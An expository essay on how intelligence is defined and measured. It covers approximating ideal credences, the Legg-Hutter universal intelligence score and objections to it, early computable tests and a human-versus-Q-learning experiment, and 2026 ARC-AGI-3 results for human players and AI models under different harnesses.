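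Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, defends approximating ideal credences, or degrees of belief. An ideally rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Field (2021), in a review also titled *Unsettled Thoughts*, questions whether an ideal that most people cannot reach is worth bothering with. Staffel answers that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and guide action better, and that several ways of measuring distance from the ideal can make this claim precise.

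Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. These add up to 1.2, so this person would pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that together return exactly $1. Lowering both credences by 0.05 cuts the certain loss from 20 cents to 10. It also reduces the error, measured by the total squared distance of the credences from the truth, from 0.20 to 0.185 if it rains and from 1.00 to 0.985 if it stays dry. Lowering both by another 0.05 makes the credences consistent and reduces the error again in both cases. Someone can therefore gain from moving partway to the ideal, without knowing whether it will rain.

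But only some ways of becoming more consistent guarantee better accuracy. If the same person lowers only the first credence, from 0.8 to 0.6, the two also add up to one and the certain loss disappears, but if it rains, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Finding a change that does guarantee better accuracy can be hard. With 100 connected beliefs, there can be about 10^30 combinations of true and false to check.

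Staffel's account also evaluates the credences, not the work of reaching them. It is therefore compatible with the results on sampling, where each extra pair of samples brings a choice closer to the ideal but eventually leaves less time for other choices. When the effort is the same either way, coming closer to the ideal does seem to help. In the flower-bed experiments, for instance, people whose preference for simplicity was further from the ideal observer's tended to make more mistakes.

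For AIXI, the choice of reference machine and Neth's dilemma make it harder even to tell which changes would bring an agent closer to the ideal. A limited agent also can't measure how far it is from AIXI, but it can try two ways of thinking on similar problems and keep the one that gets more reward in the same time.

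## Scoring people and machines on one scale

Comparing a person with an animal or a program is harder than comparing two ways of thinking, because someone has to choose problems that suit all the subjects and decide how much each problem counts. Intelligence tests avoid this by comparing people only with one another. The original IQ was a child's mental age divided by their real age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests place each person on a curve with an average of 100. Legg and Hutter argue that scoring against an average would not work for machines, because some could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the average would shift with every advance in technology.

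Researchers tend to test animals with tasks that suit human senses, but rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that did not depend on any particular senses, surroundings or goals.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Their measure adds up an agent's results over all computable environments:

score of policy π = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

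K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ in bits, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in μ. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so no environment can outweigh the others just by giving huge rewards.

The weights follow Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter find the same principle in a common intelligence test, Raven's progressive matrices. Test-takers see a short sequence of shapes and choose which shape comes next. The correct answer is the one that continues the simplest pattern.

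Apart from a constant factor, an agent's score is the reward it should expect if its environment is drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights. AIXI maximises this expected reward, so no agent can score higher, provided that AIXI and the score use the same weights and horizon. Legg and Hutter derived the score from a ranking of agents that Hutter had introduced along with AIXI, and AIXI was already at the top of that ranking, so its top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

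The score is more informative about other agents. Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue to score very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward in any other environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it can learn a little in many simple environments.

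But a narrow agent can also win if its speciality is simple enough. Suppose there are only three environments:

| Complexity of the environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 bits | 1/128 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **about 0.195** |

The specialist scores higher overall despite failing completely in two of the three environments. The generalist is perfect in those two, but would need a reward of about 0.72 in the simplest environment to match the specialist's score.

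A small change in description length can also reverse the ranking. If the simplest environment took three bits to describe instead of two, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist about 0.133. In the full sum, the number of environments roughly doubles with each extra bit, which nearly offsets the halving of their weights. Complex environments as a group therefore count for more than this example suggests, although each one counts for very little.

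### Irrelevant environments and the reference machine

The score includes a vast number of environments that nobody will ever meet. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that human intelligence is not universal in this sense, and that a test should cover the kinds of problem people face. One of his examples is that people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks have almost the same description, so the Legg-Hutter score gives them almost the same weight, but only the first resembles anything people need to do.

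Defenders can reply that any narrower list of tasks reflects somebody's idea of what matters, which is the problem researchers have with rats. As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues suggest concentrating on tasks of current and future human interest. They note that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, whereas giving human tasks more weight would exclude nothing. This is a reasonable answer, but changing the weights means choosing a different reference machine, so the score depends on who chooses it.

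Leike and Hutter's buddy environments show how badly the choice of universal machine can distort the ranking. If two agents would act differently after some history that both could produce, either can be ranked first by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment favouring that agent. So no ranking of two such agents holds on every universal machine, even if one learns very well and the other always takes the same action.

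The usual defence is to fix a simple machine before testing anyone, much as people agreed on the length of a metre. That prevents cheating and makes results comparable, but changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, whereas changing the unit of length never alters which of two objects is longer. Testers could check a ranking on several simple machines designed by different people. If the ranking held, that would be fairly good evidence that it does not depend on one odd choice of machine.

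### Learning efficiently and thinking cheaply

Chollet's main objection is to measuring intelligence by performance at all, because developers can raise a system's performance without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula gives a system more credit the further a skill goes beyond what it has already seen, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed.

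The Legg-Hutter score rewards fast learning, but how much depends on the horizon. Suppose two agents each win half their games until they learn to play, and 90% afterwards. One learns after ten games and the other after 10,000. Over a million games, they win about 90.0% and 89.6%, so their total rewards are nearly equal. Over 20,000 games, they win about 90% and 70%.

An agent with the winning strategy built in would beat both of them on total reward, although it had learned nothing. The best reply is that nobody can build in strategies for every computable environment, so an agent with a high score across all of them must have learned. This reply works for the full theoretical score, but not for any real test with a limited set of environments, because developers can prepare for those. Chollet's formula measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of programs, so it too is uncomputable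 and depends on a reference machine.

Ben Goertzel proposed a different change in 2010. His measure weights environments and goals by how much they matter to the kind of agent under study, which deals with the objection about irrelevant tasks. A second version also divides the agent's results by the computing resources it used. An agent that earns 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation scores 0.0009, which is lower than the 0.003 scored by an agent that earns 0.3 with 100 units.

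Dividing by resources brings the measure closer to the standards for limited minds that Russell, Subramanian and Wang defend, but it can favour agents that barely think. An agent that earned only 0.01 with a single unit of computation would beat the other two. A tester could avoid this by reporting results and resources separately, or by setting a resource limit and comparing what agents achieve within it.

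### Tests that a computer can run

The Legg-Hutter score is uncomputable, so a practical test has to use a finite sample of environments, limit the time in each and replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with something computable.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) traces such tests back to the late 1990s. In 1998 David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding problems of inductive inference to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2000 José Hernández-Orallo designed the C-test, a set of sequences to continue, whose difficulty is based on a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity. Then in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do well on ordinary IQ tests, which contain many sequence problems. Predicting sequences was evidently too narrow a task, and researchers turned to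 environments in which the agent acts.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published a design for such a test in 2010. They called it an anytime test because a tester can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They meant it for any subject, whatever its speed or intelligence. The test begins with very simple environments and little time for each. The environments then get more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly.

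The designers used a measure of complexity that, unlike K, can be computed. It is the length of a program in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30, and a 25-bit program that runs for eight steps has 28.

They also required that an agent acting at random should average zero in every environment, and that no environment should contain a heaven or hell that the agent cannot escape. Without the second rule, one unlucky move could decide the result. But the rule also means that the test doesn't reward caution about irreversible mistakes, which matter a great deal outside the test. Because the test adapts to each agent, its score isn't a direct estimate of the Legg-Hutter score.

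Shane Legg and Joel Veness estimated the score more directly in 2011 with the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their software generates random programs in a minimal programming language called BF and uses each one as an environment. Shorter programs come up more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards is already weighted correctly, and nobody has to calculate K. The software cuts off programs that run for too long between actions. It also uses each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent acting at random averages about zero.

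Legg and Veness tested several artificial agents. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness had helped build, scored highest, ahead of several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning. The theory predicts this order, but the result supports it only mildly, since the designers of MC-AIXI were trying to build much the same ability that the test measures.

Random sampling gives a reliable average score but little information about performance in any particular complex environment. An environment that needs a 30-bit program has about one chance in 100,000 of appearing among 10,000 samples. The method is also far too slow for testing people. At four seconds per action, a person would need more than a year without a break to complete 10,000 environments with 1,000 actions each.

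### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a program the same test, using a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's design. The test had seven environments of three to nine cells each, and each action moved the player to another cell or left it where it was. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, also moved between cells in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see all the cells and both characters, but had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next.

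Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average zero. The player had 20 moves in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest, and 350 across all of them. The researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes to finish.

The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation and updates it after every reward. The researchers chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions, which gave the program an advantage. The 20 people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have revealed the answer. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each one to one person and to the program.

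| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The program did slightly better, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The difference also did not depend on the number of cells. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the patterns that Good and Evil followed, and both people and the program earned less when the patterns were more complex. The relationship was weaker for people, possibly because they carried over what they had learned from one environment to the next, whereas the program started afresh each time.

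With only 20 people, a similar average does not prove equal ability. The reported statistics are consistent with a true human average from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it. That range still rules out the large human lead that most people would have expected.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, so rather than conclude that it was as intelligent as a university researcher, they concluded that the test had failed to place people and machines on one scale. A test may rank both people and programs sensibly within their own groups but still be useless for comparing a person with a program. Sanghi and Dowe's result with IQ tests had suggested the same.

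The researchers mainly blamed how often different kinds of environment came up, not any bias against people in the environments themselves. Preferring environments with short descriptions produces many simple patterns and almost no rich interaction. In this test, Good and Evil did not even react to the player. The researchers wanted more environments that involve other agents, respond to what the player does and let the player build on earlier knowledge. They doubted that longer and more complex versions of the same test would help, since people already found some of the patterns very difficult.

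Their argument assumes that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning. That is surely right about life in general, but someone who accepts the Legg-Hutter definition could reply that people have no great advantage in small, abstract environments. Legg and Hutter had suggested that some algorithms might beat people outside the areas for which human brains are specialised. The experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because its environments were a small, simplified sample that was not fairly drawn from all computable ones. Anyone who uses the score to compare people with machines must still decide whether a result that contradicts common opinion is evidence against the weights or against common opinion.

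### From the median person to AIXI

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, uses the Legg-Hutter score as the background for a discussion of progress beyond human abilities. Legg and Hutter are both among its authors. It describes a continuum of intelligence with three landmarks:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.
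- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about.
- **Universal AI**, meaning AIXI, is the end of the continuum. Real systems can approach it but never reach it.

People get better tools over time, and could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for help. Genewein and colleagues therefore have to specify which people they mean. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster.

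The report does not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and says that a continuum makes exact thresholds unnecessary. The score is still a useful reminder that the human level is not a natural stopping point. But nobody has measured the median person's score, and the report identifies AGI and ASI by performance on human tasks, which are weighted differently. It is therefore an assumption that a system which overtakes people on those tasks also overtakes them on the Legg-Hutter score. The tie with Q-learning shows how much the two rankings could differ.

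Genewein and colleagues also warn against carelessly comparing AIXI with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, while a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A fair test would either compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, counting rewards over a whole lifetime, or give AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised algorithm might score higher on a particular set of tasks, but AIXI is guaranteed to score higher eventually as the set grows to include more kinds of task.

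A human score reflects prior experience and inherited abilities as well as learning ability, and no existing test separates them completely. An adult playing an unfamiliar game has decades of experience, so a fair comparison would give AIXI a record of everything that person had seen and done. A newborn would be a better match for AIXI without data, but newborns inherit abilities shaped by evolution, and nobody could write out that history for AIXI to learn from.

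### People and AI models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, is part of Chollet's ARC series and is closer than earlier versions to the agent and environment in AIXI's theory. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to explore, work out how the game responds and what counts as success, then plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

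ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains where that baseline comes from. The organisation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This standard is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who gave up or failed. A typical person would also score below 100%, since they would lose points on any level where they needed more actions than the baseline.

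The claim that people can solve all the games also needs careful interpretation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that each puzzle can be solved by some people, but not that any one person could solve them all.

AI models made almost no progress on the new games at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have such uneven abilities, even if intelligence in the Legg-Hutter sense increases smoothly with computing power.

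Part of the difficulty was in the harness, the software that passes each new screen of a game to the model and sends back the model's action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense it when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with this harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness at the time.

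GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, then did better than the human baseline. ARC Prize tested it with both kinds of harness, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when necessary | 99.9% |

Astra scored 98.6% overall when run with the adapter and the maximum reasoning effort. In that run, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, because models might need far more exploration.

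The adapter result is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all run under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to succeed with the standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It used the adapter to do so, and its standard score is 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%.

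These systems succeed in a way somewhat like AIXI. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Using Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 for the games on which Opus scored below 80%, the harness reached 99% on the public games without any change to the models. AIXI also plans with programs that fit its history, but it uses all of them, while a model considers only a few promising ones. Astra did something similar without that harness, writing itself compact notes, in a kind of algebra, about where objects were and how they interacted.

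These results are strong evidence that current models can learn some unfamiliar environments from less interaction than people need. The games even favoured people, because the designers used only basic concepts that people already have and adjusted the difficulty by testing human players. For the same reason, the results cannot place Astra or the median person on the Legg-Hutter scale. The games are a small sample chosen to suit people, and those with shorter programs get no extra weight. They also have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. A model with a high score, or a person who scores at the human baseline, could still do poorly in most other computable environments.

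ARC Prize says that Astra's score is not proof of AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robustly the model can build such descriptions, and he expects many problems in open-ended tasks.

Counting actions also leaves out what happened before the first move and the computation between moves. Genewein and colleagues recommend comparing how efficiently learners learn from scratch. The games do not show that Astra does this better than people, because its training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. OpenAI's prices cover more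 than electricity, but the difference is so large that people would probably still score higher on a measure like Goertzel's, which divides results by resources.

A score relative to people also has a ceiling. Two systems that match the human baseline on every level both get 100%, even if one needs half as many actions as the other. The Legg-Hutter score would still distinguish between such systems, with AIXI at the top, but nobody can calculate it. The ARC Prize Foundation is instead preparing a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas.
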